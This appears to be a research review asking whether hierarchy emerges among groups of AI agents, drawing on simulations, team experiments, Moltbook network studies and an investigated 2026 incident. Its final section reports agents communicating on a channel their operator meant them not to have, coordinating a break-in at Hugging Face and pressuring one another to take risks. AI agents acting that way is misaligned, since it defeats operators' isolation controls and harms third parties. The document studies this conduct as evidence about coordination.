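De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, since published in *Science Advances*), tested whether language-model agents can settle on one of two meaningless options without a leader. If large groups could agree only by following someone, there would be reason to expect leaders wherever agents need to agree.

Each agent started with a random option. The program then picked one agent at a time, showed it everyone else's current choices and had it choose again. According to ScienceAlert, a science news site, the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority.

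Let m be the lead of option A, the number of agents for A minus the number for B, divided by the total. De Marzo and colleagues found that for nearly every model the chance of choosing A was close to

½ × (1 + tanh(βm))

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the majority force, which measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If 30 of 50 agents favour A, m is 0.2. With a β of 0.5, an agent then picks A 55 per cent of the time, which is less than A's current share of 60 per cent, so the majority tends to shrink. With a β of 2, the agent picks A 69 per cent of the time, so the majority tends to grow. The threshold between shrinking and growing is a β of 1.

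Complete agreement needs a stronger majority force, β, because a few agents can otherwise keep choosing the minority option. When everyone else favours A, the chance that an agent picks B is about e^(−2β). With N agents, that chance has to be below roughly 1/N, so β has to exceed half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agreed in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agreed in none. For most models β fell as the group grew, so De Marzo and colleagues estimated the size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely: about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The largest groups had few trials, with only one run of GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000. All these models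 date from 2024 or earlier and are several generations old. More capable models generally had higher limits, so, extrapolating from these results, current models may well have no limit up to 1,000 agents.

The formula is equivalent to the one that gives the stronger agent's chance of winning in the Bonabeau model. Feedback in that model makes one of two equal agents dominant, whereas here it makes one of two equal options dominant and leaves the agents equal, as when a honeybee swarm chooses between nest sites. Feedback therefore produces rank only if the advantage builds up for an agent rather than an option.

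The size limits are consistent with Johnson's argument that larger groups need leaders, but *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) re-analyzes the experiment and attributes them to the difficulty of judging from a long list which option is ahead. Agents in the re-analysis read a large lead correctly at every group size, but a narrow lead became harder to detect as the list grew. De Marzo and colleagues had argued against this kind of explanation because the models did about equally well on simple counting tasks at different lengths. If the re-analysis is right, a running tally of the votes would help a large group as much as a leader would.

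The task was also far easier than most real decisions, because neither option was better and no agent had anything to lose. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the study had found only a basic ingredient of cooperation and did not show that agents can yet manage complicated joint work. He also warned that agents that are safe on their own can settle into harmful norms through conformity, and that these norms are hard to reverse. A group without a leader can therefore still put pressure on its members.

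### Smaller simulated societies

Auber (2026) claims in *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* that hierarchy arises even where nothing in the rules favours it. Between nine and 25 agents each controlled a small square of a shared picture and had no goal for the whole. At first they drew elaborate, unrelated forms. Auber then told each agent to copy a neighbour whenever it couldn't describe the whole picture within a word limit, and the forms began to converge. In a later version, the agents also tried to predict how the picture would change. They could all see a ranking of the best predictors, and the program let them follow top-ranked agents in preference to others. Leaders and followers appeared, though the leaders changed whenever a new pattern took over.

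Unsurprisingly, some agents gained followers when the program published a ranking and let others follow the best. Auber asks whether the ranking produced the hierarchy, and answers that some agents were already imitated more than others before the ranking existed. But he had told the agents to copy their neighbours, and a square in the middle of the picture has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, while one in a corner has three. The difference in imitation may therefore partly reflect position, which he acknowledges he didn't control for. He proposes runs without visible scores and with different model families. Until someone does those runs, his conclusion that such asymmetry is "irreducible" goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from sessions of about an hour.

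Other simulations are even less informative about rank. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) describes agents deciding whether to visit a bar that is unpleasant when crowded. Most sought their own enjoyment, while one consistently acted to relieve the crowding. This difference in roles didn't place any agent above another. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) notes that existing simulations focus mainly on short-term coordination or exchanges between two agents. They therefore provide little evidence about whether authority develops over a long period.

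### Hierarchy copied from people

Language models learn from human writing, much of it about bosses, elections, armies and kings. If a group of language-model agents forms a hierarchy, their interaction may have produced it, or they may be repeating a pattern from that writing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such agents as suitable stand-ins for people in simulated societies. Their resemblance to people makes it harder to use them to study whether hierarchy arises in any complex system.

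In *Artificial Leviathan*, a 2024 simulation by Gordon Dai and colleagues, agents compete for resources in a world modelled on the political theory of Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that people would escape a violent state of nature by submitting to a sovereign. The agents first fought and then submitted to a sovereign. *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, a 2025 review, lists the simulation among those in which social structure emerges. But Hobbes's argument is among the most discussed in political philosophy and was almost certainly in the models' training data, so the agents may have been following it. The review also describes simulated economies that reproduce known regularities, such as the link between unemployment and inflation, and these too may reflect training data.

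The most thorough control would be to train agents on the same task without any human text, as Rachum and colleagues did. That works for a game with two moves but not for a task that requires language, and it is hard to remove every trace of hierarchy from a language model's training text. Researchers could still reduce the problem in three easier ways.

The Hierarchical Game calls one player the "Manager", a word with many human associations. Researchers could test how much the word influences the agents by describing the same powers under a meaningless name. De Marzo and colleagues' agents chose between options that had no meaning, so they had far fewer associations to draw on.

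Researchers could also remove the interaction between agents by sending each one messages from a different, unrelated group, so that nothing it did could affect the agents it seemed to be talking to. Any roles or ranks that still appeared would have to come from the model or the prompt.

Finally, researchers could shuffle the agents' names and positions and run the experiment many times. If feedback from small accidents decides who leads, different agents should lead in different runs, as they did among Rachum and colleagues' 300 groups. If "Agent 0" or the "Explainer" leads almost every time, the label probably determines who leads.

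A hierarchy that agents copied from people would still matter to anyone who uses agents, because it would be a reason to expect hierarchy among other agents trained on human writing. But it would not be independent evidence that complex systems produce hierarchy whatever their members are made of, because the pattern would have come from human society, which is already in the sample.

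## AI agents working on shared tasks

AI agents that write software or solve scientific problems together allow a more direct test of the efficiency argument. If hierarchy arises because it works better, leaders should appear in flat teams that face hard tasks, and teams with a manager should outscore teams without one.

Specialisation alone would not show that a hierarchy had formed. A plumber and an electrician working on the same house do different jobs, and each may have to wait for the other, but neither gives the other orders. AI agents can also divide their work without any of them taking charge.

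### Leaders in flat teams

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 12 long tasks to agents running Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small language model. The tasks ranged from speeding up programs for graphics chips to completing formal proofs. On all but one task, each agent worked for 12 hours. Some agents worked alone and others in flat teams, usually of ten. Every team member could produce a complete solution alone, and the team's score was the best that any member achieved. Members shared a forum. The prompt encouraged them to report clear successes and failures there, but reading and posting were optional.

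The forum helped on eight of the 12 tasks, where the average team of ten scored higher than the best of ten agents working alone. But it rarely produced leaders. Wang and colleagues searched the posts from 707 runs by teams of two to 32 agents for instructions addressed to a named teammate. Of the 149 runs with at least eight such instructions, only five had one agent who gave most of them throughout the run. All five were by small teams working on the same task, and they made up only about one in 20 of the roughly 100 runs on that task.

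The agent that gave the most instructions in a run typically gave about a third of them, which isn't much more than chance would produce. If each of eight instructions were equally likely to come from any of ten agents, the busiest agent would give about 30 per cent of them on average.

Good results didn't bring much prestige either. On the two tasks where Wang and colleagues examined this, the agent with the highest score at the time received 17.5 per cent of its teammates' agreements and the same share of their rejections. Teammates read that agent's posts only 26 per cent more than if they had divided their reading equally among agents.

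The count of leaders is approximate because it relies on word searches, which could miss an agent that directed the whole team without naming anyone. The prompt also told the agents that they were working on the task independently, so they had little reason to take charge.

### One agent that took charge

Wang and colleagues read one of the five exceptions in full. Five agents were using measurements from wells to find the source of groundwater pollution. An answer consisted of nine numbers, and each agent could submit one answer every two minutes. If two agents tried the same numbers, one of them wasted its turn.

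After about an hour and a half, agent 4 found a promising set of numbers. Eight minutes later, agent 2 thanked it and began to divide up the search. Agent 2 told the others which numbers to keep fixed, settled a disagreement between two teammates with a single test, and organised a relay with a particular step for each teammate to try. It wrote 31 of the run's 56 instructions to named teammates. According to the submission records, the others carried out the steps it gave them.

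Later, after a collision, agent 2 told agent 4 to wait while it continued the main search alone. Agent 4 agreed, and its submissions fell from 9.1 to 4.0 per 20 minutes. About 50 minutes later, agent 2 also took over the step that agent 4 had been waiting to try.

This is a command hierarchy, though a mild one, since the other four agents wrote 25 of the instructions. It is weaker evidence of social power, because agent 2 could not punish anyone. Agent 4 also accepted the order at once, so nothing indicates that agent 4 acted against its inclination. The agents may also have obeyed a teammate more readily than people would, because developers train language models to follow instructions.

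The team gained no obvious advantage from having a leader. Its best score was 60.3 when agent 2 took charge and 67.9 when agent 2 stopped coordinating about five hours later. By the end, the team's best score was 73.05, the fourth-highest among the ten teams of five on this task.

In 86 per cent of teams on the pollution task, agents announced which numbers they would try next so that nobody else would use them. This did part of a manager's job without giving any agent a higher rank, but it did not always prevent duplication. In two runs where Wang and colleagues could match each announcement to the submissions, about a third of the announcements named a combination that a teammate had already tried.

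### Adding a manager

Wang and colleagues tested whether managers help by replacing the forum with a manager on three tasks. One agent assigned work to the other nine, who reported back to it and could not communicate with one another. The managed teams scored lower than both flat teams and agents working alone, regardless of the total number of agents, and the gap was large on the pollution task.

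| Arrangement | Agents in total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One flat team of ten (average) | 10 | 76.5 |
| Best of ten agents working alone | 10 | 79.9 |
| Best of ten managed teams | 100 | 68.4 |
| Best of 100 agents working alone | 100 | 89.3 |
| Best of ten flat teams | 100 | 109.0 |

The best of ten managed teams scored 37 per cent lower than the best of ten flat teams, and also lower than the best of ten agents working without help.

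Comparing the managed teams with the flat teams doesn't isolate the effect of the manager, because the managed teams also lost the forum. The agents working alone are a better comparison because they had no forum either, and they still did better than the managed teams. The managed teams probably did worse because their workers often had nothing to do. The workers were instructed not to start their own work while they waited for an assignment, and the manager had to read nine workers' reports and decide what each should do next. The manager also submitted no solutions of its own.

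A manager who let idle workers continue on their own might do less harm, and one who worked alongside a forum might even help. The experiment is therefore good evidence against routing everything through a manager, but it provides little evidence about a manager who only advises.

### From ten agents to 100

Johnson's argument about scalar stress suggests that flat teams should struggle as they grow. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried larger teams, the average score was lower with 100 agents than with 64. Ten separate teams of ten also beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent.

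The fall rests on only one or two runs at each size. If a rise and a fall were equally likely on each task, all four scores would fall one time in 16, so chance could explain the pattern. The advantage of separate teams also has a cause that doesn't involve coordination. Ten teams have ten chances at a good result, and only the best one counts. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is

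μ + σ × a

where a is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. On a task that involves classifying the nodes of a network, a single agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the formula predicts 81.7 for the best of 100 agents. A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, which gives 92.1 for the best of ten teams. The measured values were 81.5 and 95.1. One large team gets only its own average, however much its results vary.

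Wang and colleagues also suspect that large teams settle on one solution too early. In one team of nine working on the pollution task, six agents resubmitted a teammate's new solution within ten minutes, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. Agents can converge on an option without following a leader, as they did in De Marzo and colleagues' simulations. Such a team needs more independent attempts, and a leader who directed everyone to the same idea would make the problem worse.

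### A thousand equal programmers

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song et al., 2026) describes a system that lets up to 1,024 agents build software without a manager. The agents received a finished program that they could run but not read, and had six hours to write their own version without internet access. Hidden tests measured how much of the original's behaviour their version reproduced. All the agents used the same model, GPT-5.6-sol, and the same prompt apart from their identification numbers.

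Each agent chose a part of the program, announced its choice, wrote the code, checked it and merged it into the common version. The agents could also message one another and post findings on a shared board. On five difficult programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3 per cent for one agent to 28.8 per cent for 128. On one of these programs, the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 33.9 per cent for one agent to 50.9 per cent for 128 and 55.1 per cent for 1,024.

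Zhan and colleagues report that the agents organised their work in more elaborate ways as their number grew.

| Agents | Examples of cooperation |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents agreed how their parts should fit together. One changed its plan after finding that it overlapped with a colleague's. |
| 32 | Several agents reviewed the same piece of code. They withdrew their approval when another agent found an error, and the author corrected it. |
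| 128 | Agents chose reviewers with relevant experience and returned to them later. Two agents worked out a procedure for testing and merging code, and others adopted it. |
| 1,024 | Several agents specialised in merging other agents' code. Others became experts in one part of the program and could take over when a colleague failed. |

Most of this is division of labour. A reviewer who finds an error has some influence, but the author decides how to fix it. The merging specialists come closest to having authority, because an agent that controls what enters the common version can block other agents' work. But an author could contact several of them, hand the code to the first one that gave a suitable answer and cancel the other requests. The prompt also allowed every agent to merge its own code. None of the examples involves one agent directing another for any length of time.

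Zhan and colleagues chose these examples from the agents' records and do not report how evenly merges, reviews or instructions were distributed, so a few agents could have handled most of the merging without this appearing in the results. The system also launched the agents gradually, one every 30 seconds in the first hour and one every three seconds after that, so the last of the 1,024 started about an hour and 45 minutes after the first. In a growing network, such a head start can be enough to make early members central.

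These forms of cooperation were only partly self-organised, although Zhan and colleagues call them entirely so. The system's designers did some of a manager's work. They wrote a prompt that described the agents as "all equal" and set out the cycle of announcing, building and merging. They also had the system prompt agents that had been idle for ten minutes and, 45 minutes before the end, tell all agents to stop adding features. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that more than 1,000 agents can work on one product without a commander. It can't show that they do better without one, because Zhan and colleagues ran no managed team for comparison.

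### Managers against peers

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared managed and flat teams, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. In the managed teams, a manager divided the task among workers, checked their results and combined them. In the flat teams, agents discussed the task directly. The main comparison used teams of up to four agents. Each team had the same total text budget as a single agent, so discussion left less text for the task itself.

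The table shows the average success rates for five of the tasks.

| Task | One agent | Managed team | Flat team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |

The averages are 47.7 per cent for one agent, 47.2 for managed teams and 48.9 for flat teams. On the sixth task, which involved typing commands into a computer, a manager reduced success from 34.4 to 27.8 per cent.

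The strongest evidence for managers comes from financial analysis. One worker could study regulation and news, another company filings and a third the firm's operations, and the manager could then combine their findings. Managed teams did 81 per cent better than a single agent, but most of that improvement didn't depend on the manager. Flat teams did 75 per cent better, and agents that never communicated, whose answers a program joined together, did 57 per cent better. The scores of managed and flat teams differed by only about two percentage points, which is small enough to be chance.

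In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. The managed team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, though the third could have done everything. Flat teams also made the mistake of dividing the work.

Kim and colleagues found that managers were good at catching errors. They estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused, on a scale where a single agent scores 1. Managed teams scored 4.4, flat teams 7.8, and agents that never communicated 17.2. Yet managed teams did not complete more tasks than flat teams, so the better checking didn't outweigh the manager's drawbacks. The reviewers in Agensh also show that checking doesn't require authority.

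Having a manager did not reduce communication, contrary to the argument from counting links. Managed teams used 285 per cent more reasoning turns than a single agent, and flat teams used 263 per cent more. But teams of only three or four agents have few links to cut, so this result is weak evidence about large teams.

Kim and colleagues also tested teams that mixed stronger and weaker models on web research. In all three companies' model families, managed teams did better with strong workers and a weak manager than with the reverse. In Garicano's model, the most knowledgeable people are at the top because they answer the questions that others can't. In the web research teams, the workers had to find the answers themselves, and the manager could not make up for what they missed.

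### Influence without instructions

Some researchers report a hierarchy even when agents influence one another in much weaker ways. In *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three simulated agents to push a box past obstacles to a target. The agents could see one another's positions and speeds but could not send messages or give orders.

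Chen and colleagues measured how much each agent's action would change if another agent's position or speed changed slightly. They scored each agent by how strongly the others reacted to it in total, minus how strongly it reacted to them in total. They treated the agent with the highest score as the leader.

This method treats almost any difference in how strongly agents react to each other as a hierarchy. Suppose two of three agents each react to the third with a strength of 0.51, the third reacts to each of them with a strength of 0.50, and the two react equally to each other. The third agent scores 0.02 and the others −0.01, so the method classifies them as one leader and two followers. Exact ties are very unlikely, so the method would probably find a hierarchy among untrained agents too, though Chen and colleagues don't test this.

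The team was a heterarchy in these runs, because different agents led at different stages of the task. When the target was at the top left, the agent in the middle had the highest score while the team pushed the box straight up. The agent that started on the right then led as they moved the box between two obstacles and turned left, and the middle agent led again on the final stretch. When the target was at the top right, the agent that started on the left led during the turn.

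Chen and colleagues trained the team for each layout from six random starting points. For the first layout, the highest score passed from one agent to another in three runs and stayed with the middle agent throughout the other three. Luck in training can therefore decide whether one agent remains the most influential. But that agent influences the others without being in charge of them, much as a slow lorry affects the drivers behind it.

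### Why the results differ

In a study by Wang and colleagues, teams of 100 agents did worse than teams of 64, while in Agensh a team of 1,024 did better than one of 128. The results most likely differ because the studies counted different things as the team's result. Wang and colleagues scored only the best member's solution, so an extra agent helped only if it found a better solution or gave a teammate a useful idea. In Agensh, every agent could add a working feature to the same program.

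Kim and colleagues held the total budget fixed and found that the number of turns grew much faster than the number of agents. Their formula predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, compared with seven for one agent. They conclude that teams of more than three or four leave each agent too little capacity for its own work. That limit may not apply when each new agent has its own budget, as in the two larger experiments. For teams that build applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that the amount of text each agent uses is lowest at about eight agents. A larger team may still produce a better result.

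Shared memory can replace some of the communication that makes large human groups hard to run. An agent that reads a shared board doesn't need to ask 1,023 other agents what they are doing or have a manager tell it. Ants coordinate in a similar way when they respond to waste that has built up in the nest. In Agensh, agents could search the board's whole history. In Wang and colleagues' teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index listed only unread posts and the newest 100 titles, which may have made earlier findings harder to use.

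Stronger models gain less from any kind of team on a given task. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded about 45 per cent of the time. When Wang and colleagues repeated eight of their tasks with a stronger model, flat teams beat lone agents at every budget on three tasks and tied them on three others.

A stronger model might also make a better manager than Qwen3.8-27B did. Zhan and colleagues note that managers usually need training to divide tasks well, but Wang and colleagues gave the job to an ordinary agent, so their result may understate what a manager with that training could do. Testing an ordinary agent is still more relevant to whether hierarchy arises by default, because a flat team has only ordinary agents to choose a manager from.

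## AI agents observed outside the laboratory

In 2026, two large groups of AI agents formed outside any experiment on groups. One gathered on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents. The other formed at OpenAI in July, when agents that the company had meant to work alone came to share a message board. Both groups were larger than any in the experiments described so far, and no researcher had written rules that gave some members a higher rank. But because researchers did not control the conditions, it is often hard to tell whether a pattern came from the agents, their owners or the software that connected them.

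### How Moltbook worked

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Agents post in topic-based communities, comment on one another's posts and vote for posts. By 2 February the site reported more than 1.5 million registered agents.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents came to use Moltbook. Their owners run OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks on the owner's computer. Moltbook offers an add-on for OpenClaw that has the agent download a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and work through it. The agent looks at recent posts, may comment on one and may write one of its own, then moves on to other things, earning nothing for taking part.

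Zerhoudi and colleagues studied a 40-day period in which Moltbook changed these instructions six times, and compared the changes with the agents' behavior. Firm limits, such as a cap on how often an agent could post, had an immediate effect. Advice to vote for good posts had almost no effect until Moltbook made voting a step in the checklist. After Moltbook redesigned the checklist in early March, the number of posts per day halved.

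This is the clearest command hierarchy on Moltbook, but it didn't arise among the agents. Instructions went only from the people who wrote the checklist to the many thousands of agents that followed it.

### How much people steered it

People also controlled individual accounts. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the computer security company Wiz, found about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of roughly 88 accounts each. According to Fortune (2026), the site had no way to tell an AI agent from a simple script.

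In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) used the timer to look for human intervention. An agent that only follows its timer should post at regular intervals, while an owner can tell an agent to post at any moment. For each agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Three gaps of four hours give a score of 0, while gaps of one, one and ten hours, which have the same average, give a score above 1.

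Over fourteen days, 9,838 agents posted often enough for Li to score them. Of these, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5, which Li takes as a sign that they acted autonomously, and 54.8 per cent scored above 1, which Li takes as a sign of human influence.

These shares are only rough estimates. About 18 per cent of the agents in the data had a score. An unreliable internet connection can also make an autonomous agent post irregularly, and a script with no AI can post perfectly regularly. The site also went offline for about 44 hours during this period, and a single long gap between posts has a large effect on the score. If an agent posted exactly every four hours except during the shutdown, and the shutdown counted as one of its 20 gaps, it would score about 1.5 and fall in the human-influenced group.

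Li used the same shutdown to check the method. Owners had to log their agents in again afterwards, so the agents with the most attentive owners should have come back first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, a much higher share than among all agents. This supports the method, though the long gap in posting may account for part of the difference.

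The distribution of comments in Li's data is also evidence of human influence. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments, often within a second of one another, and their share fell to 0.5 per cent after the platform intervened. One person probably ran all four bots, but a study that ranked agents by how much they commented would have put them at the top of the hierarchy.

### Unequal attention without a lasting elite

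Researchers began publishing network studies of Moltbook within weeks of its launch. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, recorded which agents replied to which. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, also counted votes. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, built a separate network for each day to see whether the same agents remained influential. The table compares their results with those of Zerhoudi and colleagues.

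| Study | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and Ji | One download on 2 February 2026 | The top 10 per cent of 17,417 agents drew nearly half of all incoming interactions |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January to 8 February | The top 1 per cent of accounts received 97 per cent of votes (Gini coefficient 0.992) |
| Li and colleagues | Daily networks, in a paper dated 19 February | Fewer than ten agents stood out each day, and they changed from day to day |
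| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | The Gini coefficient for karma, a score based on votes, was 0.935 |

Much of the inequality that Hou and Ji call extreme would arise by chance in a growing network. If each newcomer linked to a random member, the oldest tenth would receive about a third of all incoming links. If newcomers favored members who already had many links (preferential attachment), the oldest tenth would receive a little over half. Moltbook's figure lies between the two. Hou and Ji compared Moltbook with randomly rewired networks, but the rewiring kept each agent's number of links the same, so the comparison can't show how much of the inequality is due to chance.

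Price and colleagues found that votes were distributed much more unequally than posts, with a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for votes received and 0.601 for posts written. The inequality in votes therefore came mainly from how others responded rather than from how much each agent wrote. Without the top 16 accounts, the coefficient for votes would have been 0.837. One post received 886,840 votes, more than half the number of registered accounts. Price and colleagues couldn't see who had voted, and registering accounts by script was easy, so some of these totals may reflect bots more than popularity.

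Early arrivals received far more votes than later ones. Among agents that posted, the first quarter to arrive averaged 1,692 votes each, and the last quarter averaged 1.9. The medians, which a few huge totals can't distort, were 21 and 1. Early agents had more time to collect votes, but an agent that arrived on the first of the twelve days had only four times as long as one that arrived on the tenth. Price and colleagues say that preferential attachment could explain the pattern, but that early accounts may also have had more skilled owners, better posts, less competition or help from the platform.

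The data behind these studies have large gaps. Price and colleagues worked from 20,040 posts, while Ning Li collected 226,938 over fourteen days. Price and colleagues could also get at most 100 comments per post, so they undercounted replies to the most popular posts. The dates don't quite match either. Ning Li reports that the site was offline on 2 February, but Price and colleagues count 7,899 posts that day, and Hou and Ji downloaded their data that morning.

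Li and colleagues' finding that the leading agents kept changing is compatible with the other findings, because attention can be concentrated every day without any agent having a lasting rank. Suppose 100 agents together receive the same number of comments each day. Ten of them receive half, divided equally, and the other 90 receive the rest, also divided equally, with a different ten on top each day. The Gini coefficient would be 0.4 every day. After ten days, each agent would have been in the top ten once and all would have the same total, so the coefficient for the whole period would be 0.

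Moltbook's agents did not take turns this evenly, since the totals over 12 days and over 40 days were also very unequal. But these totals can't show that the same agents stayed on top. An author with one hugely popular post on day 3 would still lead the count on day 12, even if nobody read anything else it wrote.

Li and colleagues measured influence with PageRank, which gives an agent a high score if it receives comments from agents that receive a lot of attention. They sorted each day's agents by score, found the largest gap between adjacent scores, and counted every agent above it as a "supernode". Some gap is always the largest, so the method finds at least one supernode on any day, however equal the agents are. We can therefore learn little from the number of supernodes, but more from how their identities changed, because if there had been a lasting elite, the same agents would have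 appeared again and again.

The turnover would be stronger evidence that AI agents resist hierarchy if more of them had stayed. Price and colleagues found that nearly half the accounts posted or commented only once, and that the median time between an account's first and last action was about two and a half minutes. Animals form clear rankings when the same individuals meet repeatedly, but agents on Moltbook mostly didn't meet each other repeatedly. In the data of Zerhoudi and colleagues, only 3.3 per cent of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms.

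The agents that stayed hardly reacted to one another. Li and colleagues found that an agent's later posts became more like its own best-received ones no more than expected by chance. Commenting on a post did not make an agent's own writing more like that post either. The researchers also posted questions on the site about who its most influential users were. The agents did not agree on any, and their answers often referred to things that did not exist. An agent could therefore collect votes on Moltbook without gaining prestige.

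Some other studies describe the same inequality as hierarchy. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) finds that a few agents have far more connections to other well-connected agents than the rest do. It calls this a "hierarchical structure" and concludes that an elite core drives trends on the site. But this concentration of connections doesn't show that the core influenced what the other agents did.

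*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports a "stable core-periphery structure" with a core of 140 agents, each linked to at least 49 others in the core. This measures how densely the agents were linked in one network, so it can't show that the same agents remained central from day to day. In the same data, agents that commented a lot tended to lie on the shortest paths between others, while receiving many comments was much less closely related to that position. An agent could therefore become a bridge between groups mainly by commenting widely.

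Hou and Ji describe Moltbook as a "hybrid human–AI system" because people wrote the agents' prompts and goals. This human influence limits what either side can conclude. Owners and bots may have caused part of the concentration, and a lasting elite may have failed to form because agents followed a checklist to look at new posts and then leave.

### A shared message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents shared a message board during a test in which OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main source on how the agents organised themselves is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

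These agents were much more alike than Moltbook's. About 95 per cent were copies of one internal research model and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had given them roles on the board. They had a reason to cooperate, since many were stuck on similar problems. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

An agent that the others usually called PHASEONE became a major coordinator, although it arrived about ten hours after another agent had started the board. That agent gave PHASEONE a summary of the work so far. PHASEONE then sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, and many of those agents passed parts of the work on to others.

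METR estimates that PHASEONE gave about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent by 11 July, as it became less active and other large coordinators became more active. If 1,200 agents had each given the same number of assignments, each would have given less than 0.1 per cent of the total. Even at 5 per cent, PHASEONE gave about 60 times an equal share. Flat teams rarely have leaders, so this group is an exception.

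METR also randomly sampled 30 agents' runs and found that nine of the agents had at some point received tasks that traced back to PHASEONE. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly a half. This result could also occur without long chains of delegation. If each agent received three or four assignments and one assignment in ten came directly from PHASEONE, about 30 per cent of agents would get at least one from it. The evidence for chains comes from METR's reading of the messages, in which agents often delegated parts of their assignments.

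The agents also developed conventions for sharing work, using words such as "hold", "veto", "owner" and "stop" to avoid interfering with one another. METR reports that coordination still sometimes broke down into conflict.

METR acknowledges that these findings are uncertain. It had records of slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board, and some of their communication happened elsewhere. To calculate PHASEONE's share, the investigators had to compare counts from two different methods of deciding whether a message was an assignment. Any resulting error could make every share too high or too low, but it could produce the fall from 20 to 5 per cent only if it changed over those two days.

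The investigators could read only a small part of the material themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They warn that these agents may have exaggerated how well coordinated the group was. The agents were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR found no case of them lying, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed.

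### Coordinators or rulers?

Tomer Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, argues for calling this an "emergent hierarchy" because the agents were peers with no assigned roles, yet some came to give directions and others to follow them. Simon, a Microsoft researcher who previously studied how people communicate in disasters, compares the agents to the groups that people form after an earthquake or a flood, in which coordinators often appear without anyone appointing them.

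In his view, the evidence doesn't establish a stable rank, an enforceable command or control over resources. He notes that some agents refused to join in or challenged the others. He gives less weight to a pattern that appears in only one of the two incidents, and his example of agents directing others comes only from the July incident. In an earlier incident that year, OpenAI agents also shared information on an unauthorised channel.

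In *The Hermon Moment*, the philosopher Grinbaum (2026) goes further in separating the role of leader from the agent who fills it. Several agents coordinated different projects, and PHASEONE was not the main coordinator of the break-in. When a coordinator disappeared, its projects could pass to a successor. Grinbaum concludes that the group as a whole had more authority than any member. He argues that press accounts, one of which described a "hierarchical quasi-government", simplified this by presenting temporary coordinators as leaders.

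One exchange that Grinbaum takes from METR's report supports his view. An agent had promised to take part in an experiment that might keep it from completing its own task, and then asked for a delay. Its recorded reasoning included "We should obey collective". Another agent reminded it of its promise, and the first agent decided to keep it. METR also describes recruiters, some appointed by PHASEONE, who looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to take such risks.

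This comes close to social power, because agents gave up something of their own after others pressured them. But the pressure relied on promises and on the benefit to the group, and neither Simon nor Grinbaum describes a coordinator that could punish a refusal. An agent with little budget left also had less to lose by agreeing, so its agreement is weaker evidence that others could make it act against its inclination.

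The incident is better evidence of a mild command hierarchy. A few agents gave far more assignments than the rest, and other agents carried them out. To fully establish even that, investigators would need to know how many assignments those few agents accepted from others, because an agent that gives 50 instructions and follows 50 doesn't rank above the others.

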